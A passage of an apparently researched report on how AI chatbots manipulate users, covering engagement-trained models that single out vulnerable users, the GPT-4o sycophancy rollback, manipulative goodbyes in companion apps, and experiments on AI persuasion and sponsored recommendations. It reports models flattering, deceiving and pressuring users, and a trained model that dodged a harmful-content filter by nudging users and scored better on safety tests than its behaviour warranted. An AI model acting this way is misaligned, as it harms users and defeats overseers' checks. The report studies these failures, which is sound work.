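Two obvious remedies fell short. Mixing ordinary safety training into each round did little to reduce harmful behavior in the therapy-talk task, even when it made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead steered users away from making them, which the filter was less likely to detect.

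Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem too. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. These tests seldom contain the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour, so evaluators have to look at conversations like those the model was trained on.

Williams and colleagues also let the model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. This reasoning is uncertain evidence of intent because it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

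It is unclear how far these results apply to real products. The simulated users rewarded bad behaviour by design, and Williams and colleagues concede that the action-advice setting is unrealistic. They found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, but even the largest of these, with 27 billion parameters, is small. Rewarding the model over conversations of up to ten turns did not make it noticeably more harmful, apparently because the training became unstable, so the worry about long time spans remains mostly theoretical. The experiments do show that ordinary training can teach a model to identify a vulnerable minority of users without anyone instructing it to. It is unknown how often real users give feedback that would teach a model to do this.

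### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Within days it was clear that the new version flattered people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt that Sunday night and started restoring the previous version the next day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

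The update combined several changes that had each looked good alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check. It adds that stored memory can worsen sycophancy in some cases.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. But its automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was a weak check because it counted thumbs-up ratings and similar signs of approval, so a model that had learned to win approval was bound to do well.

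OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company calls it an early assessment and has not published a test that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up reward. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks using such ratings at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

For its next major model, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and made a low score part of the reward. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives sycophancy scores on a fixed set of test messages of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for the standard version of GPT-5 and 0.040 for the version that reasons at length. In early trials, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. Anthropic has reported sycophancy scores 70 to 85% lower for its Claude 4.5 models than for Claude Opus 4.1. Newer models have since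 replaced all of these.

The commentary *GPT-5s Are Alive* accepts that less blatant flattery is a large improvement for now, but argues that penalising the flattery a company can detect will eventually teach models a kind that users do not notice. The booking task gives this worry some support, since the filter there replaced a lie with a nudge, but it does not show that this happened to GPT-5. Meanwhile, companies still face customer pressure in the opposite direction. After users complained that GPT-5 was too formal, OpenAI made it warmer, adding small touches such as "Good question". OpenAI's internal tests found no increase in sycophancy, according to its announcement, which is reproduced in the forum post *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*.

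### What people click and what they endorse

The gap between a proxy and what people want is easier to see in ranked feeds, because researchers can ask users about the posts an algorithm chose. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, did this with 806 American users of Twitter, now X. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets the engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They then mixed the two sets and asked the person about every tweet.

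The tweets that the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the most recent ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24). People wanted to see the algorithm's choices only slightly more than the most recent tweets (0.06), and for political tweets they preferred the recent ones (0.18). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-based ranking, so on politics the ranking held people's attention with tweets they would rather have seen less of.

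The participants were crowdworkers, younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and they judged tweets one at a time instead of scrolling. But more recent studies have had similar results. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users in which posts that conflicted with a user's stated values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose the values they wanted their feeds to reflect, and ranking posts by those values produced an order unrelated to the engagement-based one.

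A feed that people do not endorse may not be manipulating them, and it may not change them much. Milli and colleagues mention experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithm on political polarisation over periods of up to three months.

What people say they want is also an imperfect proxy for a platform to train on. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by the participants' own answers, the feed became less angry, but mostly because it showed fewer tweets from political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before.

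### When coming back is a sign of value

A company can reply that people return to a product because it is good. Irvine and colleagues assume this, and one of their results supports it, since avoiding replies that users rejected retained more people than prolonging conversations did. Agreement can also have value. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied Reddit discussions about ChatGPT and found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirming replies for comfort. They conclude that eliminating sycophancy altogether may be a mistake. But people who post about ChatGPT are not typical users, and some in the same discussions compared its validation to an addiction.

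Retention figures cannot settle this, because they rise in either case. A company could learn more by removing a feature for a random group of users and measuring something other than use, such as sleep, spending or mood. If sessions get shorter and people are no worse off, the extra minutes were probably worth little to them. Northwestern (2026) describes an experiment of roughly this kind on social feeds. Researchers compared an engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed and with one that demoted toxic posts and very frequent posters. The feed with demotions cut people's exposure to toxic content, and they enjoyed the platform as much as before, so the toxic posts were not what made it worth visiting for them.

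Another test is to tell people how a feature works. A runner who learns why her app schedules rest days will probably keep using it, but a user who learns that a companion's sad farewell was kept because it delays people from leaving may start to ignore it. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, showing people a chatbot's tactics and incentives removed most of its influence. Timing also matters, because a reply that feels supportive late at night may look different after the user has spent money.

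A company has to look beyond the average, whatever it measures. In the betting example, most of the answers to a survey of all 1,000 users would come from the 980 who got good advice. The company would have to find the other 20, using the same clues the model used to pick them out, and ask them separately.

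## Emotional pressure in conversation

Researchers have found that some companion apps used by millions of people reply in a hurt tone when a user says goodnight, as in Tom's case. These replies are a conversational dark pattern, which works through a chatbot's messages instead of the layout of a screen. *AI Watchdog* (2026) contrasts the pre-ticked boxes and countdown timers of ordinary websites with manipulation that a language model generates in real time and tailors to the user.

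A regulator can photograph a countdown timer and order the company to remove it, because the timer looks the same to every shopper. But a chatbot's plea may never appear twice in the same words, and it can draw on the preceding conversation. If a user has just described a row with her manager, for example, the chatbot can ask her to stay a little longer because she sounds too upset to sleep. She would probably take this for kindness, and it might help her.

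In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) drew 37 dark patterns from the design literature, including needlessly prolonging conversations and simulating vulnerability. The list covers what chatbots could do but gives little information on how often they do it. They point out that a pattern can emerge from a model's outputs without any designer intending it. Knowing that a chatbot is software does not make people immune. Luria says in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) that very few users are mistaken about this, but they still respond socially.

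### The farewell audit

The best evidence on how often chatbots put emotional pressure on users comes from goodbyes, because the user has just said they want to leave. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues studied goodbyes in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026). They held 200 short conversations on each of six apps. After the chatbot's fourth reply, they sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now", and two people classified the chatbot's response.

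The share of replies to farewells that were manipulative was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a mental wellbeing app, produced none. The study's headline figure of 37% is the average excluding Flourish; the rate across all 1,200 farewells was 31%.

The table lists the six tactics with the results of two later experiments. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics.

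| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A plain goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
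| Fear of missing out | An offer to show the user a selfie | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Coercive restraint | The character grabs the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on regardless | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The researchers used new accounts or fresh conversations, so the audit shows how the apps treat new users. Long-standing users may get more manipulative replies, or fewer. According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), only 11 to 20% of users say goodbye before leaving, depending on the data set, although on some apps more than half do so after long conversations. If the 37% rate held for everyone who says goodbye, roughly 4 to 7% of departures would get a manipulative reply.

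### What kept people talking

De Freitas and his colleagues then ran experiments with more than 3,300 American adults, and registered their analysis plans in advance. In the first, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. The software then prompted them to say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five tactics from the audit, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

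All five tactics prolonged the conversation. The strongest was a teaser that played on the fear of missing out, in which Jessie had "one more thing" to say before the user left. It raised the average number of further messages from 0.23 to 3.60. This is the source of the claim that manipulative farewells increase engagement "up to 14x". The multiple is so large partly because hardly anyone writes again after a plain goodbye. The teaser added 82 seconds to the conversation, and the guilt-inducing "I exist solely for you" added 26.

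Participants rated how angry, curious and guilty Jessie's reply had made them feel, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. The researchers tested whether each tactic raised a feeling and whether people who felt it more strongly also wrote more or stayed longer after saying goodbye. Curiosity accounted for part of the teaser's effect. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words under every tactic, but not for the extra time, which fits a quick retort such as "Are you threatening me?" Neither expected enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effects. Guilt may take longer than 15 minutes of acquaintance to develop, so this result may not apply to someone who has talked to the same companion for a year.

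This kind of analysis cannot rule out that something else caused both the feeling and the behaviour. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, gives clearer evidence about enjoyment. The teaser raised average curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment stayed between 56 and 58. The teaser worked equally well after five or fifteen minutes of conversation.

Politeness also kept some people in the conversation. The researchers read 250 conversations from the first experiment in which the participant had written again after a manipulative reply. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely. One person, whom Jessie had just forbidden to go, offered to come back after eight in the evening. A company's dashboard would count all these replies as engagement.

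The experiment was artificial because participants said goodbye when the software told them to, rather than because they were tired or had an appointment. It shows that a single line can delay people from leaving, but not how long it would keep working on someone who reads it every night.

### What the tactics cost the provider

In the last experiment, 1,137 people read one short exchange with an app from an invented company and gave their opinion of the app. Coercive restraint and emotional neglect hurt the company most, making people much more inclined to quit the app, warn others about it and think the company deserved a lawsuit. The teaser did not measurably increase any of these reactions, although it had kept people in the conversation longest. A company that dropped only the tactics its customers complain about would therefore keep the most effective one.

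De Freitas tells Karpas that people are not very good at noticing this kind of manipulation. However, participants in his own study rated the teaser as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, although they didn't hold it against the company. Noticing may still help, since De Freitas reports that curiosity is less likely to keep people in the conversation when they perceive an intention to manipulate. The harm to the company is uncertain, because people who say they would quit an imaginary app may not cancel a real one.

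Companies can also make money when their chatbots provoke anger. For *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, Hiniker, Chen and colleagues interviewed people who consider themselves in a romantic relationship with an AI. Some described chatbots that accused them of not really loving them or of being interested in someone else. One said these arguments quickly used up the free messages, after which the app asked for money.

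### Where the replies come from

The audit recorded what the apps wrote but could not show why they wrote it. A company may have scripted the replies or asked for them in its system prompt. Training for engagement may have reinforced them, or the model may have imitated human dialogue, including scenes from novels and films where lovers beg each other to stay.

Users may also be responsible for some of this pressure. The researchers chose popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and a user's description of a character can make it clingy. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) mention a Character.AI character named "possessive boyfriend".

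Chai's result fits poorly with the theory that engagement training is the main cause. Its developers had openly selected replies that kept users writing, as Irvine and colleagues describe, yet it had the lowest rate of the five apps. Chai may have changed its methods since, and the researchers tested it through a programming interface, which might not behave exactly like the app. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressure, but not whether its designers achieved this through training or instructions. Separating the causes would require running the same model with and without the company's prompt and comparing versions from before and after engagement training, and outsiders can rarely do either.

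### Tests of general-purpose models

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 of the models behind general-purpose assistants with 660 prompts designed to elicit six kinds of behaviour: favouring the developer's own products, fostering friendship to retain users, sycophancy, posing as a person, producing harmful content, and altering the meaning of a text while rephrasing it. Each model answered every prompt once, and three of the models then judged all the answers, including their own. On average, the judges found the targeted behaviour in 48% of cases. For fostering friendship, the average was 77%, with models ranging from 41% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 97% (Llama 3 70B).

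These percentages do not describe ordinary use, because the prompts were meant to provoke the behaviour. The retention prompts also have little to do with leaving. In a typical one, a lonely user describes a terrible day and asks the chatbot to be a friend for a while. The judges look for attempts to foster friendship, so a model can score badly by giving the user what they asked for. Kran and colleagues single out friendliness that misrepresents what the chatbot is, but the judges' instructions cover any friendliness that could increase use. Human annotators agreed with the judging models on this category in 81 to 88% of cases, which is respectable but cannot show that the category itself amounts to manipulation.

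Later tests try to separate support from bonding. In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) sent 368 emotionally loaded prompts to Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4, and classified each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining boundaries or neutral. Replies that reinforced companionship were much more common in all four models. *CompanionBench* (2026) uses whole conversations in Chinese and English, and rewards models for choosing the right times to challenge the user as well as to comfort them. Models built for role-play were the most immersive but scored near the bottom, so performing warmth well is evidently a different skill from supporting someone.

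Curiosity hooks also appear in assistants. Hiniker and colleagues read the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and often found a cycle in which the chatbot praised the request, answered it and offered something more. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant would reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…". An offer to turn a recipe into a shopping list is often useful, but withholding the interesting part of an answer only gives the user a reason to reply.

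Most of the models in these tests now have successors. Repeating the farewell audit on the newer models would take little effort, and it would measure pressure when the user is saying goodbye, which is when their wishes are clearest.

### Companions that never have to leave

Conversations between people end partly because both get tired or have somewhere else to be. An AI companion can keep talking at any hour, for years, so the user always has to be the one to stop. Knox and colleagues call this the absence of natural endpoints. They attribute it to the fact that software doesn't age, companies want to keep customers, and there is no custom for ending such a relationship.

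Users can feel emotional pressure even without a manipulative farewell from the chatbot. One Replika user reported reading that deleting an account erases the companion. The user knew the companion was a program, but could not work out how to make sure it would be all right without them, and stopped talking to it for a day.

Knox and colleagues also discuss how companions tend to arouse protective feelings. In one experiment they cite, people left a small humanoid robot on more often when it fearfully objected to being switched off than when it didn't, and many gave compassion as their reason. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, De Freitas argues that companions appear to need care as well as give it, so users come to feel responsible for them. One user Hiniker and colleagues interviewed had a companion that would suddenly write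 "Don't abandon me" during a cheerful chat. The user sometimes comforted it and sometimes pressed the button for a different reply, then felt bad about having erased the first one.

Knox and colleagues say that most of the links they draw between these traits and lasting harm are hypotheses. They also concede that it is unclear whether the way human relationships end does any less harm than a companion that never leaves. They propose modest changes, in which a companion becomes less needy over time or its story reaches a happy ending. Some Tamagotchis, the pocket-sized digital pets of the 1990s, grew up, found a partner and moved out, which presumably upset their owners less than a pet's death from neglect.

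### Friends protest too

A defender of these apps could fairly criticize how the audit counted premature exit, the most common tactic it found, because people do the same. A host who asks whether you are leaving already is being polite, and De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that we might say goodbye "like 10 times before leaving". The tactic also hardly affected people's intention to quit. Even without every reply that contained it, at least 246 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps, or about a quarter, would still count as manipulative.

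Comparing the harsher tactics to human behavior does little to excuse them, because people manipulate each other too. After the first experiment, some participants posted on Reddit comparing Jessie to possessive former partners.

When an ordinary friend objects to your leaving, he usually does want you to stay. He also has to get up in the morning, so he loses sleep too if you stay, and he can change his mind when he sees that you are exhausted. An app doesn't need sleep, and its owner may earn more the longer you stay. If engagement training produced the app's objection, the training reinforced it because it had kept many other users in the conversation longer, whether or not they were glad to stay.

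A user who chooses a possessive boyfriend character is a harder case, because they may enjoy his protests when they try to leave, and removing them would spoil the story. But the same user may still want to get to sleep on time. The app could let the character sulk within the story, then have him break character when the user says they have to sleep.

A considerate goodbye is hard to specify. Knox and colleagues recommend that an AI companion wish the user a good time with friends and add "I'll be here when you get back." Hiniker and colleagues classify an almost identical line as coaxing: "just come back whenever you can, I'll be here". An evaluator would learn more by saying goodbye a second time and recording whether the chatbot still tries to continue the conversation.

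## How much AI can change beliefs and choices

Experiments with more than 100,000 participants in total show that AI can change what people think of a law, where they invest and what they buy, at least when researchers pay the participants and choose the subject. More is at stake in these decisions than when a chatbot acts hurt as someone says goodbye, which may keep them in the conversation for another minute. It is less clear how much of AI's influence in the experiments is manipulation, and how much would occur in ordinary use.

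### Google DeepMind's experiments

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their view of a topic on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about it. About a third of them read information cards. The rest exchanged at least five messages with Gemini, which had a covert goal, such as getting them to prefer a risky investment. The cards also favoured one side, so the experiments didn't compare the chatbot with neutral advice.

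Gemini worked under one of two sets of instructions. With explicit steering, the system prompt told it to use particular manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt. With non-explicit steering, it received only the covert goal and an instruction not to deceive people or make up facts. The topics came from three domains, and in each one participants could act on their final view:

- In public policy, they considered a proposal such as letting British police use live facial recognition. They could then sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group.
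- In finance, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a stable fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a real bonus of about a dollar on their strategy.
- In health, they compared two supplements, such as a fast sleeping tablet that leaves some users groggy and a slower one that does not. They could then ask for a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial pack.

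The funds, supplements and campaign groups were fictitious, as participants learned at the end. Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as strengthened if the person moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale they already leaned towards. They counted it as flipped if the person crossed the midpoint to the side the chatbot or cards supported.

The results are reported as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. In finance, 316 people strengthened their belief after talking to the explicitly steered model and 328 did not, which gives odds of 0.96. Among those who read cards, 99 did and 489 did not, which gives odds of 0.20. Dividing the first odds by the second, unrounded, gives an odds ratio of 4.76. A ratio of 1 would mean that the chatbot and the cards had the same effect. The share of people who strengthened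 their belief was 49% with the chatbot and 17% with the cards, so it was about three times as high, not nearly five.

In the table, the number before each slash is for explicit steering and the number after it is for non-explicit steering. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 1.46* / 1.39* | 4.76* / 3.53* | 1.04 / 0.73* |
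| Flipped belief | 2.10* / 1.83* | 3.44* / 3.05* | 1.42* / 0.79 |
| Signed the petition or sought advice | 1.34* / 1.25* | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52* / 1.38* | 1.16 / 1.02 |

Compared with the cards, the chatbot had its largest effects in finance, where 62% of people who talked to the explicitly steered model staked some of their bonus, against 52% of those who read cards. In health it had little effect, and with non-explicit steering it strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. This is partly because the cards were more persuasive in health, perhaps because they took the form of reviews by other users. There, 58% of people who read them strengthened their belief, almost as many as the 59% who did so after talking to the explicitly steered model, which was itself a larger share than in finance. Akbulut and colleagues also suspect that Gemini's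 safety training made it stiff on medical topics, and participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable there.

Results also varied by country. In policy and health, Indian participants were more willing than British and American ones to sign, seek advice or spend money, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. A company that tested its model only on Americans could misjudge its effects in other countries.

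### More manipulation, similar results

Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to look for eight manipulative cues in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear, false urgency and blaming an out-group. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies with explicit steering and in 8.8% with non-explicit steering, but none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two kinds of steering. Across all three domains, only three of the twelve comparisons showed a significant difference, all in beliefs rather than actions.

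The 8.8% shows that a covert goal alone can produce some manipulation. In experiments by Sabour and colleagues, summarised by Smith and colleagues, agents with hidden objectives but no instructions about tactics also steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions.

In the DeepMind conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour, while blaming an out-group and casting doubt on other sources of information were associated with more change in belief. This does not prove that fear and guilt backfire, because Gemini may have used them when people were already resisting. The counts of these tactics are also uncertain, because the model that counted them was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but agreed with human judges on only 57% of a set chosen for its difficulty.

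If cues add so little, one-sided argument probably caused most of the effect. Whether that makes the result less worrying depends on the definition of manipulation. A sound argument for the risky fund is not manipulative under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, though, both versions of Gemini manipulated people whenever the concealed goal influenced their decisions. The outcome measures cannot distinguish people who changed their minds for good reasons from people who were tricked.

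### Facts, true and false

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, measured how much chatbots can change political opinions. In the study, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position. The conversations covered 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100. The average conversation moved them 9.4 points towards it compared with a control group. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved participants by an estimated 15.9 points, and those who had initially disagreed by 26.5. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the initial effect.

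The researchers gave the models eight different instructions. The most effective was to supply facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Techniques from psychology were less effective, and moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the plain instruction. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues report that Lin and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) also found that chatbots moved voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

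Many of the claims that made this look like rational persuasion were wrong. Across all the models, 81% of claims were accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, rather than the reason people changed their minds, because telling a model to fabricate evidence did not make it more persuasive. That version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when it used information. Nobody can check that many in the nine minutes a typical conversation lasted, so people had little chance to examine the reasons they were given.

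Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and had the chatbot send the highest-rated of at least 12 drafts. Chai used much the same method to prolong conversations. Choosing replies this way raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which matched an earlier version of GPT-4o. Training a model with ten times as much computing power was associated with a gain of only 1.6 points. Organisations much smaller than OpenAI or Google can therefore build persuasive AI.

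### Chatbots against paid persuaders

A persuasive effect of nine points is hard to interpret without knowing what a person could achieve. Schoenegger and colleagues found that language models could out-persuade people who were offered a bonus for persuading others. But those people were ordinary online workers, so Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited stronger persuaders. They held a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The people being persuaded did not know whether they were talking to a person or to software.

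| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. Some returned for further sessions, where they studied their own transcripts and saw what the AI would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap to about four points.

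The AI's speed and longer messages seem to explain most of the difference. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Schoenegger and colleagues had linked AI's advantage partly to emphatic words such as "absolutely", but in this study the AI used fewer of them than the humans did and was still more persuasive.

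Listeners knew that someone was arguing with them, but they were poor at noticing false claims. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether the listener felt the other party had made things up.

Most of the persuasion wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

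### From opinion to action

Changing someone's opinion does not necessarily change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports on 14,779 British adults who had the chance to sign a real petition with their name and email address. In two experiments, a conversation with a persuasive AI raised signing by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the models and instructions that changed opinions most did not gain the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was the best way to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign, although it still added 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies added 23.7 points.

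A likely reason is that the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions changed mainly among those who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already did. Getting supporters to act may be harmless, and campaigners do it routinely. But an evaluator who measures only beliefs can miss much of a chatbot's influence, and the instructions that look safest in a test of opinion may not be the safest in use.

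AI can also get people to give away money. In a separate experiment with the canvassing firm, each participant had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21, mostly using concrete facts about what a donation achieves. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

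### Sponsored recommendations

Companies have a more direct interest in what people buy. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 regular e-book readers picked a book to receive after the study. Some used an ordinary search page and others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers chose one in five books at random to be "sponsored", so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest, and people choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time.

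The last column of the table gives participants' average score for spotting the promotion. Each person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

| How the sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| High in the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
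| The chatbot argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The chatbot argued for them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The chatbot argued for them and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving books to the top of the list had little effect in search or chat, but letting the chatbot argue for them nearly tripled the share of people who chose one. The labels and warning did not significantly reduce this effect, which suggests that rules relying on disclosure alone may not work well. Concealing the promotion made it harder to spot but also less effective, presumably because a chatbot that must seem impartial cannot push as hard.

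It is harder to tell whether the buyers lost anything. When the researchers offered a dollar in exchange for the book, about a third of participants kept the book, and the share did not differ significantly between conditions. After participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points where the chatbot had argued for sponsored books, and by about one point in the search condition. Most people, then, stood by choices that a sponsor had shaped, perhaps because many books would have suited them equally well. That is less likely to be true of a mortgage or a medicine.

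OpenAI says that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers. If so, its advertisements are closer to the placement conditions, where the effect was small, than to the conditions in which the chatbot promoted the products. The effect of advertising therefore depends largely on whether providers let payment influence the chatbot's answers.

### Does personalisation help?

The evidence conflicts on whether AI is more persuasive when it tailors its arguments to personal data, as many critics expect. Companies hold plenty of such data. Akbulut and colleagues report that Matz and colleagues (2024) found AI-written messages significantly more persuasive when tailored to a reader's psychological profile. But in the 2025 experiments on British politics, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added only 0.43 points on average, and never more than one point. They gave some models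 the person's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on further details such as age, gender and party.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the studies may disagree because they define personalisation differently. A personality profile indicates what kind of appeal someone responds to, while age and party add little to what a model could guess from the person's opinion. The format may also matter, because a chatbot can respond to people's objections as they raise them, while a single message must be tailored in advance. Even the "unpersonalised" chatbots in the political experiments could therefore adapt to the listener, so giving them personal details would add less.

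The topic may also make a difference. In an earlier study of political messages by Tappin and colleagues, untargeted messages shifted opinion on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but an opinion about immigration shifted clearly only when the researchers targeted the messages. None of these studies tested an AI companion that has stored what a user confided over a year, and a small average effect from targeting by age and party affiliation is weak evidence about that case.

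### Persuasion outside the paid experiment

The study closest to ordinary use is a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built their own assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states, who used it for everyday tasks for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each user's view of a universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Everyone else had an unmodified assistant, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

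A single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert argument, which moved it by 0.034. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these effects amount to shifts in support of 21 percentage points after the open conversation and about one point after the covert argument. The one-point shift is too small to distinguish from chance.

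The covert campaign failed partly because the subject seldom came up. The assistant raised it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. Exposure would have been even lower if the researchers had not added economic news and suggested topics after the first five weeks. When the assistant brought the subject up, it typically used 54 words to discuss it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Some of the effect had probably also faded before the final survey. Among people who had a conversation with a suitable opening in the last 24 hours, opinion moved by 0.099 standard deviations, a larger effect but still well short of 0.36.

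Even this restrained campaign risked driving customers away. Participants rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it after the study, although they had not used it measurably less during the eight weeks. Arguing more forcefully might have persuaded more people, but it would have made the campaign easier to detect. The bookshop experiment showed a similar trade-off, since the chatbot persuaded fewer people when it hid its intent.

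Paid experiments can show what changes a persuasive conversation causes, because researchers assign people to conditions at random. Some of the effects lasted for months, so they are unlikely to be mere politeness towards the researchers. But the researchers choose the subject and pay people to discuss it, so these experiments do not show how often such conversations would happen otherwise. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for a week in September 2026, a few weeks before the midterms, when only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting.

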